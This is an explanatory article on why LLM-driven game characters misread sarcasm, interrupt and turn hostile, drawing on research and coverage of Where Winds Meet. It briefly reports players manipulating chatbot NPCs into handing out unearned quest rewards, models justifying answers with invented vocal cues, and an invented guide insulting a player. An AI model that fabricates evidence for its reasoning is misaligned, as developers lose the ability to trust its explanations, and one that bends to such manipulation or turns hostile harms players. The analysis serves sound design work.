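# Why AI game characters misread sarcasm, speak out of turn and become hostile

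## How does an AI game character hold a conversation?

A non-player character (NPC) is a video game character controlled by the game, such as a shopkeeper, a guard or an enemy. For decades, writers scripted every line an NPC could speak, and players picked their replies from a short menu. A large language model (LLM), a program trained on a large amount of text, can instead generate the dialogue by predicting one small piece of text after another. This lets a player type or say anything and still get an answer. A game character whose dialogue comes from an LLM is an AI character, whether it is an opponent, a guide or a teammate. In *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games*, Mian, Bradbury and colleagues (2026) screened 377 papers, analysed 42 of them, and found that the field still has no shared test of how believable these characters are.

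An invented scene shows how a conversation with an AI game character can go wrong. Bram, a friendly AI guide, travels with three players, Ana, Cole and Mei. When Cole misjudges a jump and falls into a trap, Ana tells him, "Great jump, genius," and Bram thanks her for the compliment. The players find this funny and spend the next hour teasing each other and Bram. Then Mei misses a turn, and Bram tells Mei to learn the game, despite having instructions to be warm and encouraging.

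Bram's thank-you contains two separate mistakes. First, Bram missed Ana's sarcasm. The literal meaning of her words was praise, but the intended meaning was closer to the opposite. Second, Bram had no reason to answer, because the addressee (the person Ana was speaking to) was Cole. Fixing one mistake would not fix the other. If Bram had recognised the sarcasm and joined in with a joke about Cole's jumping, it would still have been butting in. If Ana had said "great directions, genius" to Bram, a reply would have been welcome, but Bram would still have needed to recognise the sarcasm. The remark to Mei is a third kind of failure, one of tone. Bram may have understood the situation and picked a reasonable moment to speak, but it was still hostile.

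### From a remark to a reply

A chain of programs, most of which are not language models, turns Ana's speech into Bram's spoken reply. *Symbolically Scaffolded Play* (Figueiredo and Elumeze, 2025) describes one such chain in *The Interview*, a detective game in which a single player questions two suspects and discusses the case with an interviewer who judges the player's work. All three characters run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A speech-recognition service turns what the player says into a microphone into text, and the game treats a long pause as the end of the player's turn. The game then puts together a document for the model, the model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud.

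Speech recognition strips out the tone of voice. Ana might drag out "great" or laugh on "genius", but the transcript contains the same three words either way. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) compared a speech model that received both a transcript and a separate signal for prosody, the melody and rhythm of speech, with a version that received no prosody signal. On a benchmark about the speaker's emotion, gender, age and accent, average accuracy was 64.8% with the prosody signal and 38.1% without it, although the model's understanding of the words hardly changed. The benchmark did not test sarcasm, so the result is only indirect evidence about remarks like Ana's.

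Some newer models take in sound directly and need no transcript, but the benefit is limited. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026), which compares these models with systems that transcribe first, reports that they retain more acoustic detail than they use. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) similarly finds that the models register how someone spoke but often make no use of it. Players who type avoid transcription errors, but typed words carry no tone of voice.

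The game then assembles the document for the model. Engineers call this document the context, and it contains all the text the model receives when it writes a reply. In *The Interview*, the context combines excerpts from the backstory, a prompt for the particular character, the dialogue so far and the player's latest remark. Mian and colleagues found that the most common design, used in 24 of the 42 papers, is similar. A single model receives one prompt with the character's personality, the recent conversation, the state of the game world and some rules, and returns a line of dialogue or a description of an action.

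The model has no access to anything the game leaves out of this document, and games leave out a great deal. In 33 of the 42 papers, the model receives only a partial text summary of the world, and in four it receives no world state at all. In dialogue systems for players, the summary tends to be a flat list of objects with no record of where they are in relation to one another. Suppose Bram's context lists the party's location, its equipment and everyone's health, but not the fact that Cole fell into a trap four seconds ago. Taking "Great jump" as praise and thanking Ana is then a fair guess, and the mistake comes from the code that assembled the context.

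This weakness was known early on. *Large Language Models and Games* (Gallotta, Todd and colleagues, 2024) compared an LLM in a role to a performer in improvised theatre rather than an actor who has studied a part, and recommended giving it the current state of the environment along with the conversation to keep the improvisation on track. A more recent result suggests how much the game's own records can help. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversational coach that guides players through a series of competitive matches. When the coach relied on prompting alone, human annotators judged it accurate about the game in 20.0% of sessions. When its developers moved the decisions that depend on game state into explicit rules over structured records, the figure rose to 83.5%, across 200 logged sessions. This result covers one coach in one setting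 and measures factual accuracy, not social tact, but Bram is unlikely to understand a joke about a fall if it has no record of the fall.

The model then takes time to generate its reply. Mian and colleagues collected delays of 2.6 to 15 seconds for cloud-hosted versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, though only seven of the 42 papers reported any measurement. Those models are now old and faster setups exist, but even three seconds is a long time in a group chat. Cole may have climbed out and changed the subject before Bram's answer to Ana arrives.

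A studio can pass the reply through a filter, a separate check that blocks or replaces text, before players receive it. Only two of the 42 papers built runtime guardrails of any kind. A filter can also lose information if it examines each line in isolation. "Learn the game" contains no slur or threat. Whether it is hostile or harmless banter, teasing that everyone involved takes as friendly, depends on who said it, to whom, and what came before it.

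The last step is the synthetic voice. *The Interview* cuts the apparent delay by sending each sentence fragment to the synthesiser as soon as the model finishes it, so the character starts talking before its reply is complete. As Luo and colleagues point out, a game cannot silently revise what a character has already said aloud, so a check on the complete reply comes too late for its opening words. They also note that a hint can wait in the playback queue until the player has left the scene, and that when a player interrupts a character, the game must cancel both the leftover audio and the text still to come. The written line may not specify how the voice should deliver it, and a gentle joke read flatly can sound like contempt.

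### Where the character is kept

The language model behind Bram keeps no memory of the past hour, even though players naturally think of him as having been there throughout. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer sends the full history of the conversation with every request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise describes each request for text as independent of the others. Both companies offer ways to store a conversation between requests, which spares the developer from resending old messages but does not give the model its own memory of having been Bram. Anthropic's version is still in beta, and a thread can expire five minutes after its last use.

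So the character is text, and the model processes that text again for every reply. The text begins with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which players normally don't see. The system prompt sets out Bram's persona: its personality, what it knows and how it talks. The rest is whatever the players, the game and Bram have added since. Anthropic notes that the earlier replies in this history need not have come from the model. A programmer could insert a line in which Bram insults Mei, and the model would receive it as one of Bram's earlier replies.

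Model makers do give the standing instructions special weight. According to OpenAI's *Create a conversation*, instructions from the developer take precedence over instructions from the user. But that rule applies when instructions openly conflict, and an hour of teasing contains few instructions, though it can still change the character. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) explains that the opening prompt can give only a brief sketch of a character, and that the conversation then extends or overwrites this sketch, which changes the role. If Bram's system prompt runs to 300 words, and the group produces 20 short lines a minute at eight words each, an hour of play adds 9,600 words. The prompt describing Bram as a friendly guide is then about 3% of the context, although that share does not determine what he will say.

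Long game sessions also cause the opposite problem. In the study by Mian and colleagues, every paper that tried to carry memory between exchanges acknowledged that contexts fill up, summaries lose detail and characters contradict themselves. A developer who trims the history to save money may remove the record of the trap but leave in the jokes about it. Retrieval, in which the game searches old records and puts the relevant ones back into the context, also introduces errors. Luo and colleagues distinguish what a character can recall from what the game has recorded, because a remembered remark may describe a plan, a mistaken belief or something a player later corrected. If Mei jokes that Cole has died forty times today, the game may later give Bram a summary that lists this as fact.

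### From one player to three

Every design that Mian and colleagues reviewed assumes one player talking to one character, which settles many questions. In *The Interview*, any remark is for the character, and any long pause means the character should respond. Neither rule holds when Ana, Cole and Mei share a channel, because most remarks are for another human and a pause may only mean that somebody is busy with a monster.

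The format of the context adds to the difficulty. Chat interfaces such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's label messages by role, mainly "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model. Three players therefore share one label unless the game puts the speaker's name before each line. If the players have separate microphones, the game can identify each speaker, but a programmer may still neglect to include the names. Without them, Ana's insult and Cole's groan seem to come from the same person.

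Names show who is talking, but not to whom. According to *Know Your Role, Take Your Turn* (2026), a system in a group conversation has to infer the addressee and cannot assume one fixed partner. *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue* (2025) tested GPT-4o on this with three-person conversations in Japanese. The model correctly identified the addressee of a question explicitly directed at one person. In two less explicit examples, it answered that the last remark was for nobody in particular, though each was meant for a specific person. Later models may do better. A human can fairly easily tell who "Great jump, genius" is meant for, because everybody just watched Cole fall.

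Groups also hold several conversations at once. Ana and Mei may argue about the map while Cole asks Bram for a potion, and the chat log mixes the two, so Mei's "no, the other one" appears right after Cole's request. Friends also refer to jokes from last week, or from school, that no log contains. Some players deliberately provoke the character. Mian and colleagues treat this as a security problem particular to multiplayer games, since one player who manipulates a character's state changes it for everyone who meets that character later in the session. Because Bram has one history shared by all players, if Cole spends ten minutes insulting it to see what happens, the insults may affect how it replies to Mei.

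### Where Winds Meet

Studios have already released characters of this sort. One large example is *Where Winds Meet*, a martial-arts role-playing game set in tenth-century China, which Everstone Studio released in China at the end of 2024 and worldwide in November 2025. About 190,000 people were playing at once on Steam, the PC games store, when PC Gamer published *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs*. Kicevski (2026) reports in *Where Winds Meet's Jiangnan Region Will Bring Over 15,000 NPCs to Hangzhou* that an expansion is due on December 25. Luo and colleagues describe other deployments, including Fortnite's Darth Vader, the *PUBG* teammate Ally, Ubisoft's prototype Teammates and the text adventure AI Dungeon.

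Only some of the characters in Where Winds Meet are chatbots. The game marks them, and players can avoid them, according to PCGamesN's *Wuxia action RPG Where Winds Meet rockets up the Steam charts*. *Where Winds Meet AI chat turns NPCs into improv partners*, from the guide site AllThings.How, gives the fullest account of how they work, based on play rather than on anything the studio disclosed. The player types into a chat box, or speaks and lets the game transcribe. Each character has a hidden condition for the player to meet. For example, Zhao Dali, a lonely guard, must come to believe that he might find a wife, and Li Laizuo, a pompous officer, must accept orders that were not his idea. A player who meets the condition rises in the character's friendship ranks and receives small weekly gifts. A reset button clears the conversation, and the character forgets everything.

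Players immediately began testing the characters' limits. One told Zhao Dali that he had made the player's character pregnant, demanded child support and then said the child had died. Zhao Dali went along with all of it. Another asked him what to cook with ketchup and potatoes, and he suggested frying the potatoes but said ketchup was not available in the Song dynasty. Kotaku's *Where Winds Meet Players Are Finding Clever And Sexy Ways To Screw* (2025) reproduces an erotic role-play from a player's screenshot and describes a player who ended a quest by repeating everything a character said as a question. GosuGamers' *Where Winds Meet players outsmart AI NPCs to easily get sidequest rewards* describes others who talked characters into giving them rewards for side quests they had not done.

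Some characters turn violent. GamingBolt's *What’s the Deal With Where Winds Meet’s NPC Chatbots?* describes one attacking a player who calls him a "little guy" and refuses to hand anything over. The guide site reports that Li Laizuo also attacks when a player angers him. Bram's outburst is different because his writers asked for a friend, while a proud officer who draws a sword over an insult may be doing what his writers wanted.

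The game is less informative about the other two failures. Although it is a multiplayer game, the reports describe chats between one player and one character, so the character rarely has to work out who is speaking to whom. The reports best document pliability, a character's readiness to accept whatever a player asserts. Many players liked that. Wccftech's *Where Winds Meet AI Chatbot NPCs Are Unironically The Game’s Best Feature* (2025) is enthusiastic about the chatbots, and one player quoted by PCGamesN found the fighting poor and the conversations the most fun part of the game.

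We can't work out a failure rate from any of this coverage. The evidence is mostly Reddit posts and screenshots, which players share because they are funny or shocking, leaving out the polite exchanges that came before. The PC Gamer writer had yet to see one of these characters utter a slur, but that is one journalist's experience. The number of screenshots also depends on how many people play the game. Mian and colleagues imagine a game with a million daily players who each have 50 exchanges with AI characters, or 50 million replies a day. If one reply in a million went badly wrong, that game would produce 50 alarming screenshots every day, while a far less reliable game with a small audience might produce none. A screenshot can prove that a character said something, but it may not show which step in the chain went wrong, because it leaves out the system prompt and usually the earlier conversation.

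## Why does an AI character take sarcasm literally?

An AI character takes sarcasm literally when the model's context lacks the facts that make sarcastic praise absurd, or when the model has those facts but fails to connect them with the remark. Philosophers and linguists studied how listeners make that connection long before language models existed, and they proposed three main answers.

### What Ana is doing when she says it

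*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) assumes that people in a conversation are cooperating. They expect one another to be relevant and clear, and not to say things they believe to be false. Grice says a speaker flouts one of these rules by breaking it so openly that nobody could be misled. The listener then looks for another meaning that would make the speaker cooperative. In Grice's example of irony, a man whose close friend has betrayed his secret to a business rival says, "X is a fine friend." His audience knows about the betrayal, and he knows that they know. Unless the remark is pointless, he must mean something related to it, and the most obvious candidate is the opposite. Everyone watched Cole fall, and Ana knows they did, so by the same reasoning she means that it was a bad jump.

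But Cole is lying in a trap and already knows that the jump was bad, so Ana had no reason to speak if she only meant to tell him that. Popa-Wyatt (2014) objects that Gricean accounts only swap one meaning for another, and so leave out the attitude that irony expresses, such as scorn or teasing.

In *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction*, Sperber and Wilson (1981) explain irony as a kind of echo, in which the speaker repeats a thought to show her low opinion of it. If Cole had shouted "watch this" before he leapt, Ana would be echoing his confidence, but if he had said nothing, she could only be echoing the general hope that jumps go well. Critics consider such vague sources a weakness in the theory. In *Irony and relevance*, Sperber and Wilson (1998) replied that irony always echoes something, even when the source is hard to identify.

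Clark and Gerrig (1984), in *On the pretense theory of irony*, propose that an ironic speaker pretends to be a foolish person addressing an uninformed audience, and expects her real audience to see through the act. Ana pretends to be a spectator foolish enough to admire the jump, speaking to imaginary listeners foolish enough to believe her. When Bram says thank you, it responds as one of those listeners would, which may be why the players find it so funny. Sperber (1984), in *Verbal Irony*, answered that pretence might describe parody but fails to explain many kinds of irony. Wilson (2006), in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, reports that some people see no real difference between the two accounts, and others have combined them.

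A game developer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because each theory identifies different information that Bram needs. On Grice's account, Bram needs to know what happened and who saw it. To recognise an echo, it needs to know what Cole said before he jumped. To recognise that someone is putting on an act, it helps to know how these three people normally behave with one another.

### Which clues change the reading

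Grice says a listener relies on the words and whom they refer to, the assumption of cooperation, the surrounding context, background knowledge, and the fact that both sides have all of this and know that they do. Changing one fact at a time in Bram's scene shows how much the listener depends on them.

| What is different in the scene | Best reading of "Great jump, genius" |
|---|---|
| Nothing: Cole fell, everyone saw it, and the three are friends who tease each other | Friendly mockery of Cole |
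| Bram's context has no record of the fall | Sincere praise, for somebody unknown |
| Cole lands the jump and finds a hidden chest | Sincere praise, with "genius" as an affectionate exaggeration |
| Cole falls, but Ana was reading her map and thinks he made it | Sincere praise, based on a mistake |
| Ana is the one who falls | Ana mocking herself |
| Bram leads the way and falls | Mockery of Bram |
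| Ana and Cole are strangers, and Cole has asked her to stop | An insult |
| They are friends, but this is Cole's fifth failure and Ana's voice is sharp | Real irritation in the form of a joke |

In the map example, the game's log contains the fall, so a system that only compares praise with events would wrongly classify Ana's praise as sarcastic. She isn't being sarcastic, because she doesn't know about the fall. To avoid this mistake, the game would have to record what each player could see as well as what happened.

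*Sarcasm Analysis using Conversation Context* (Ghosh, Fabbri and Muresan, 2018) points out that people also often struggle to recognize sarcasm in a line read in isolation. It gives the example of a tweet about having one more reason to feel great about flying. The sarcasm makes sense once the reader knows that the tweet answers a post explaining that window shades stay open during take-off so that people can see a fire. In the paper's experiments on tweets and forum posts, neural networks given both the previous message and the current one detected sarcasm better than a network given only the current one.

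### How well models label written sarcasm

Early chatbots could miss sarcasm even when they had every clue they needed. Yakura (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability Using a Psychiatric Screening Tool*, gave six models a test that clinical researchers had designed to help distinguish what was then called Asperger syndrome from similar conditions in children. The test has five questions about metaphor and five about sarcasm, each with five possible answers. In one sarcasm question, an old lady enters a completely overgrown garden and remarks on how beautiful it is. The right answer is that she finds it messy, but no model chose it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both answered that she finds the garden lovely.

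Those two models got four of the five metaphor questions right but only one of the five sarcasm questions, the average score for random guessing. A group of 199 children aged eight to ten averaged 4.1 on metaphor and 3.3 on sarcasm. Five questions are too few for a precise estimate, but the garden question is informative because the story states that the garden is a mess. Adding the trap to Bram's context might not have helped a model of that generation.

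*SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a much larger test, compared eleven large language models with eight smaller models on six collections of tweets and forum posts. The smaller models, which had trained on labelled examples of sarcasm, did better overall. GPT-4 was the strongest large model and sometimes beat the smaller ones. On one set of online debates, GPT-4 Turbo had a macro-F1 of 78.7, against 69.9 for a small model called RoBERTa. An F1 score falls when a model misses sarcasm or reports sarcasm that isn't there. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

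Most of these tests check only whether a model can tell if a line is sarcastic. *Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether five models could name the type of sarcasm, using 690 lines from television dialogue. Its seven types include self-deprecating sarcasm, polite sarcasm (such as an insincere compliment) and obnoxious sarcasm (such as "Nice driving! Did you get your license in a cereal box?"). Ana's remark to Cole is close to the obnoxious type. If she had said it about her own fall, it would be self-deprecating.

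Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best accuracy, at only 57.1%. About half the lines are not sarcastic, so a program that always answered "not sarcastic" would get about 50%. Claude correctly labelled 91% of the sincere lines but only 10% of the polite sarcasm, on which human agreement was 57%. The highest macro-F1 for any model was 0.37, compared with 0.67 for a trained human annotator.

Claude got its 57.1% when the prompt told it to reason step by step, but studies disagree on whether that technique helps. In SarcasmBench, giving models a few examples without any reasoning worked better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that step-by-step logic doesn't suit sarcasm because people grasp it intuitively and all at once. In Sarc7, step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of all five models but lowered macro-F1 for three of them, which means those three got more lines right overall but did worse on average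 across the types. The sharpest contrast is in *RAM-SD* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), where GPT-4o averaged a macro-F1 of 67.75 on four datasets when it answered directly. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered this to 55.67, but a prompt that told the model to look for contradictions raised it to 70.73.

That last result counts against the idea that reasoning is unsuited to sarcasm. Success seems to depend more on what the reasoning steps are about and whether the model has any facts to reason from. A model given an isolated tweet and a general instruction to think carefully can easily come up with a situation in which the words are sincere.

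Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, describe steps that might be more useful. One component rates how positive the words are, from −1 to 1. Another identifies the situation, and a third rates how positively people would normally judge it. If the two ratings have opposite signs, and neither is within 0.05 of zero, the remark is a candidate for sarcasm. When Cole falls into a trap, "Great jump, genius" might get 0.8 for its words and −0.7 for the situation. If he lands the jump, both ratings are positive and there is no mismatch. A further component estimates what the speaker intends, and a simple statistical formula combines the results. The estimate of intention matters in the map example, where the signs differ but Ana means what she says.

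In their system, a language model has to make up the situation because the datasets contain only the text. A game can look up what happened. Examples of other people's sarcasm may be a poor substitute for that information. Zhou and colleagues built a system that retrieves similar labelled remarks before classifying a new one, and it scored 87.10 on tweets. On television dialogue, which is closer to a group of friends talking, it scored 69.32 with or without the retrieved examples.

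The newest models in these text tests are Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. The leading models of late 2026 are considerably more capable, so these scores are not a reliable guide to how they would do. The results are more useful for showing what kinds of mistakes to look for.

### What happens when the model can hear

Giving the model Ana's voice as well as her words helps less with sarcasm than one would expect, at least in the models that several 2026 experiments tested.

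In *CLASH*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) made three altered versions of each line in recordings of English and Mandarin conversation. The first kept the words clear but flattened much of the pitch and loudness, the second kept the melody of the voice but garbled the words, and the third combined both changes. They then measured how well Qwen3-Omni, an Alibaba model that processes sound directly, separated sarcastic lines from sincere ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen sarcastic line gets a higher sarcasm score than a randomly chosen sincere one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

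The model reached 0.775 with the original English recordings, 0.669 with clear words and a flattened voice, and 0.370, which is worse than chance, with the voice preserved and the words garbled. Part of the drop to 0.370 came from recording length, because sarcastic lines in the English set were longer and the model gave long stretches of unintelligible speech lower scores. After the researchers corrected for length, the version with clear words still had an advantage of 0.135 in English and 0.148 in Mandarin.

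The model did react to the voice. Restoring the melody to fully neutralised English lines pushed the score towards "sarcastic" in 82.5% of cases. But it did so almost as much for sincere lines as for sarcastic ones, and the model answered "not sarcastic" every time. The original delivery still helped when the words were clear, as the gap between 0.775 and 0.669 shows. In Mandarin the gap was smaller, and it nearly vanished when the researchers compared only lines from the same conversation.

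Models may also rely on the wrong vocal cues. *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the speed, pitch and loudness of artificial voices. Human listeners relied mostly on loudness, while the model relied mostly on slow speech, and their ratings were not significantly correlated.

Training can improve sarcasm detection. In *SarcasmReasoner*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small speech-and-video model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, on examples of reasoning from a larger model, then rewarded it for correct answers and for citing evidence that was in the recording. Its macro-F1 on lines from English-language television rose from about 55 to 72. They added the reward for evidence because these models sometimes justify an answer, even a correct one, by citing a mocking tone or an eye roll that isn't there. A developer who reads such an explanation in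 Bram's logs could easily conclude that the model had understood Ana's voice.

### Hearing sarcasm in a sincere remark

A character that has learned to look for sarcasm can mistake sincere remarks for it. Suppose Mei says "Great directions, Bram" and means it. If Bram takes this as a dig and answers defensively, it insults a player who was being nice. This is arguably worse than thanking Ana, which at least made people laugh.

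In *When Models Hear What They Expect*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that sound can cause this error. They tested two Qwen models on English sitcoms and Chinese stand-up comedy, first with only a transcript and then with the recording added. For Qwen3-Omni on the English lines, adding the recording reduced missed sarcasm by 7.5% of all samples but increased false alarms by 9.8%, because the model labelled more lines as sarcastic overall.

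The sincere lines that the models mistook for sarcasm tended to have a higher pitch and more pauses, or more irregular ones. Real sarcasm in the English recordings was lower in pitch, louder at its peaks and longer. The models seemed to be responding to a stereotype of expressive speech. To check that pitch and pauses were the cause, Chen and colleagues took sincere lines that the models had classified correctly, raised the pitch by about 9% and lengthened the existing pauses. The models then labelled between 34% and 61% of the English lines as sarcastic, depending on the model and the type of audio. The same changes also affected Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, but less often, changing between 5% and 17% of its answers across the two languages.

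Players talking while they fight a monster also tend to raise their voices and pause oddly. If the stereotype carries over to games, Bram would be most likely to mistake sincerity for mockery when players are excited. This is a guess, because Chen and colleagues used only performed television speech, and they know of no comparable collection of natural conversation with both audio and sarcasm labels.

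Written words can mislead a model in the same way. Gao and colleagues describe a sitcom scene in which one friend catches another in a fib and talks about a lane "frequented by liars. Like you, you big liar!" The annotators marked this as not sarcastic because the speaker playfully means what he says, but every model labelled it obnoxious sarcasm. The researchers then tried a prompt that told models to compare the emotion of a remark with the emotion of the situation. With this prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 33% of polite sarcasm, up from 10%, but its accuracy on sincere lines fell from 91% to 66%.

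A trade like that looks better in a benchmark than it would in a game, because many benchmarks contain equal numbers of sarcastic and sincere lines. In a balanced set of 1,000 lines, a detector that catches 80% of sarcasm and wrongly flags 10% of sincere remarks would flag 450 lines, 50 of them wrongly. If only 11.4% of the 1,000 lines were sarcastic, the proportion in the Mandarin recordings that Sun and colleagues used, the same detector would flag about 180 lines, roughly half of them wrongly. Bram's players may be sarcastic at a different rate from either of these, so a studio would have to measure the rate in its own game. It probably varies a lot between a group of old friends and a group of strangers.

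### From a correct label to a good reply

Even if Bram's model correctly labels Ana's remark as sarcastic, it still has to identify Cole as the target and teasing as the purpose, then produce a suitable response. These are separate abilities, and the benchmarks mostly measure sarcasm detection.

Sarc7 partly addresses the second, because its categories distinguish mocking oneself from mocking somebody else. In *MuVaC*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) go further by training a system to explain a sarcastic remark as well as detect it, on the theory that people recognise sarcasm by first understanding what the speaker means. An explanation that identified Cole, the fall and the teasing would help Bram far more than a yes or no.

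None of these tests measures whether a model can reply well to Ana. Gao and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write sarcastic lines of each type, but writing sarcasm on request is a different skill from responding to a friend's joke. Bram could understand everything and still reply badly. It could announce that Ana was being sarcastic and that the jump was actually poor, which would spoil the joke. It could tell Ana to be kinder, even though Cole is laughing. It could add a harsher insult, which might be fine from Mei but unpleasant from a guide whose job is to encourage people. It would do better to tell Cole that there is a ladder on the left side of the pit, or to say nothing.

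The detection tests also alert the model to possible sarcasm by asking about it. CLASH prompted the model to determine whether the speaker was sarcastic, and the other tests used much the same question. In the game, the model receives only a persona, some chat and an instruction to write Bram's next line. It may respond with a cheerful thank-you even though it would have answered the direct question correctly. A developer could add that question as a separate step before each reply, but this would add delay and cause false alarms because the model would be looking for sarcasm everywhere.

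These tests also use tweets, forum arguments, short written stories, scripted television, stand-up comedy and recorded conversations, which are all very different from the live game chat Bram has to interpret. In game chat, a sarcastic remark might be three misspelled words, the event that explains it may have happened on screen, and two other people may be talking about something else. Sitcom writers also make their jokes clear to a general audience, while Ana's only have to make sense to Cole and Mei.

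## Why does an AI character speak at the wrong moment?

An AI character speaks at the wrong moment mainly because a chat model replies whenever a program calls it, and the simplest way to build a game is to call the model after every message. In a party of four, each member should be silent most of the time. People manage this through turn-taking, a set of habits that determine who speaks next and when.

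### The rules people follow

Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974) set out the rules of turn-taking in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*. The rules apply whenever a speaker reaches a point where the turn could end, such as the end of a question. If the speaker has selected someone to go next, for example by name, that person should speak. Otherwise, anyone else may start, and if nobody does, the speaker may continue.

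When Ana says "Great jump, genius," she selects Cole without naming him, so any groan or comeback should come from him. Bram takes Cole's turn by saying thank you. If Ana asks, "Bram, is there another way up?", she has selected Bram, and it should answer. If she tells the whole party, "Well, this is going badly," Bram, Cole or Mei may speak, but none of them has to. If nobody speaks, Ana may add, "Let's go round."

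Remarks to the whole party are hard for a program to handle because the turn-taking rules determine who may speak next, but not who will. *Analysing Next Speaker Prediction in Multi-Party Conversation Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, by Mori, Inoue and colleagues, found that models tend to name one participant too often in these cases. Giving the models the turn-taking rules reduced the bias. *Who Speaks Next?* (2024), which applies the 1974 rules to AI characters in a murder mystery game, adds that speakers in a group need names and glances to show who goes next. Bram can get names from the chat, but glances only if the game records them.

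### Why the model always answers

A chatbot normally replies whenever the user sends a message. That works when there is only one user. *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026) explains that training teaches a model to give the best possible response to a prompt, on the unstated assumption that every prompt deserves one. The model must also output something each time a program calls it. *LLMs of Catan* (Martinenghi, Donabauer and colleagues, 2024) noted that developers had tuned most chatbots of that time for conversations between two parties.

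If the game sends every line of party chat to the model, Bram will answer every line unless the developer makes silence an available reply. Nama and colleagues' dataset uses a lone greater-than sign for silence, and a game could recognise a sign like this and display nothing. Alternatively, the developer can use a scheduler, a separate part of the system that decides whether a character speaks now and can avoid calling the model when it should not.

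Models get some practice at declining to answer, but mostly when they lack the facts. Nama and colleagues point out that in a group, a participant may know something useful and still need to keep quiet. Bram may know the map by heart, but if Mei is already explaining the route to Cole, a second explanation gets in the way.

A developer could tell Bram to speak only when somebody uses its name. That would prevent the thank-you to Ana, but it would also prevent most of what makes a guide useful. In the When2Speak dataset of 16,000 group conversations, 86.2% of the AI's contributions came without anyone explicitly addressing it. Language models wrote those conversations to the researchers' specifications, so the figure doesn't show how often real players want unprompted help.

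### Four timing errors

Bram can get its timing wrong in four ways. It can answer a remark meant for another player, as it does with Ana's joke. It can interrupt, for instance by replying when Mei has said only "Bram, where's the..." and stopped to dodge an arrow. It can reply too late, telling Cole which lever to pull after he has pulled the other one. And it can stay silent when a player is talking to it, perhaps because Mei asked "and then where?" without repeating Bram's name.

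Fixing one of these errors often makes another worse. If Bram waits longer after each pause, it interrupts less but replies late more often. Requiring players to say Bram's name stops it from answering remarks meant for other people, but makes it ignore Mei's follow-up question. A developer who hears only that "Bram's timing is bad" can't tell which way to adjust it.

### Voice and text

In voice chat, the system must first detect that a speaker has finished. Spoken dialogue systems have traditionally waited for a fixed length of silence, according to *Triadic Multi-party Voice Activity Projection for Turn-taking in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2025). When people talk, the gap between two speakers is usually 100 to 300 milliseconds. Producing an utterance takes 600 to 1,500 milliseconds, so listeners must start preparing their reply before the other person stops. A character that starts preparing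 its reply only after a silence will be slower than the humans around it.

Shortening the required silence doesn't solve the problem. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) notes that pauses within one person's turn are typically longer than the gaps between turns. With a short limit, Bram therefore cuts Mei off whenever she stops to think, while with a long one, he is slow to reply every time.

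Newer detectors also use the words. While the AI is listening, the detector in *XTurnix* (2026) chooses whether the AI should keep listening or start speaking. While the AI is speaking, the detector chooses whether it should continue or stop. It makes a new choice at every pause and every update to the transcript. A detector like this could recognise from the words that "Bram, where's the" is unfinished. But it labels each message as coming from either the user or the AI, so it has no obvious way to represent Ana talking to Cole. Even a perfect detector of this kind could detect only that Ana had finished, not whether it was Bram's turn.

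Text removes the first problem because a posted message is complete, though a player may still spread one thought over three messages. Many messages also need no answer, and some have more than one addressee. Martinenghi and colleagues worked with chat logs from 45 online games of Settlers of Catan, a board game about trading resources. In these logs, a player can respond to one person's offer and propose a trade to somebody else in the same turn. If Mei types "no thanks Cole, Bram do you have rope?", Bram should answer only the second half.

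### When the reply comes too late

A reply that fits the conversation when the model starts writing it may no longer fit when it appears. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a text-chat game in which an AI plays under a human identity. The model took about 11 seconds to generate a reply, and deliberate delays to imitate reading and typing brought the total to about 25 seconds. The system held back messages that arrived during generation, so the reply could not take them into account. If Bram's party produces 20 lines a minute, about eight new lines would appear in 25 seconds.

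A character's design greatly affects how long it takes to respond. In *Emotion-Aware and Context-Grounded Dialogue Agents for Personalized Video Game Interactions* (2026), a game character took 14 to 20 seconds to respond when a language model summarised the player's emotions, but only 5 to 8 seconds when a specialised component did so. The quality scores were almost the same.

Players notice these waits. Mian and colleagues cite a game with 15-second delays in which 40% of participants named the delay as a problem. *An Empirical Evaluation of AI-Powered Non-Player Characters' Perceived Realism and Performance* (2025) asked players of a virtual-reality interrogation game, which had an average delay of seven seconds, whether they would have enjoyed it more with shorter waits. Their average answer was 3.61 out of 5. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent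 Virtual Agents* (2025) varied the delay in spoken conversations between 54 people and virtual agents. When participants picked a favourite agent, 57% chose one that replied after 1.5 seconds, and 61% most disliked one that took 6.5 seconds. If speed made no difference, each figure would be about a third.

*When NPCs take their time* (2026), by Roso, Srebot and colleagues, studied 34 people talking to LLM-driven characters in a role-playing game. According to Luo and colleagues' summary, slow word-by-word delivery hurt the experience more than the wait before the first word. A developer might therefore do better to hold Bram's reply briefly and then show it at a comfortable reading speed. The study is small, though, and a wait at the start may be more damaging in a group, where Cole can answer Mei's question before Bram does.

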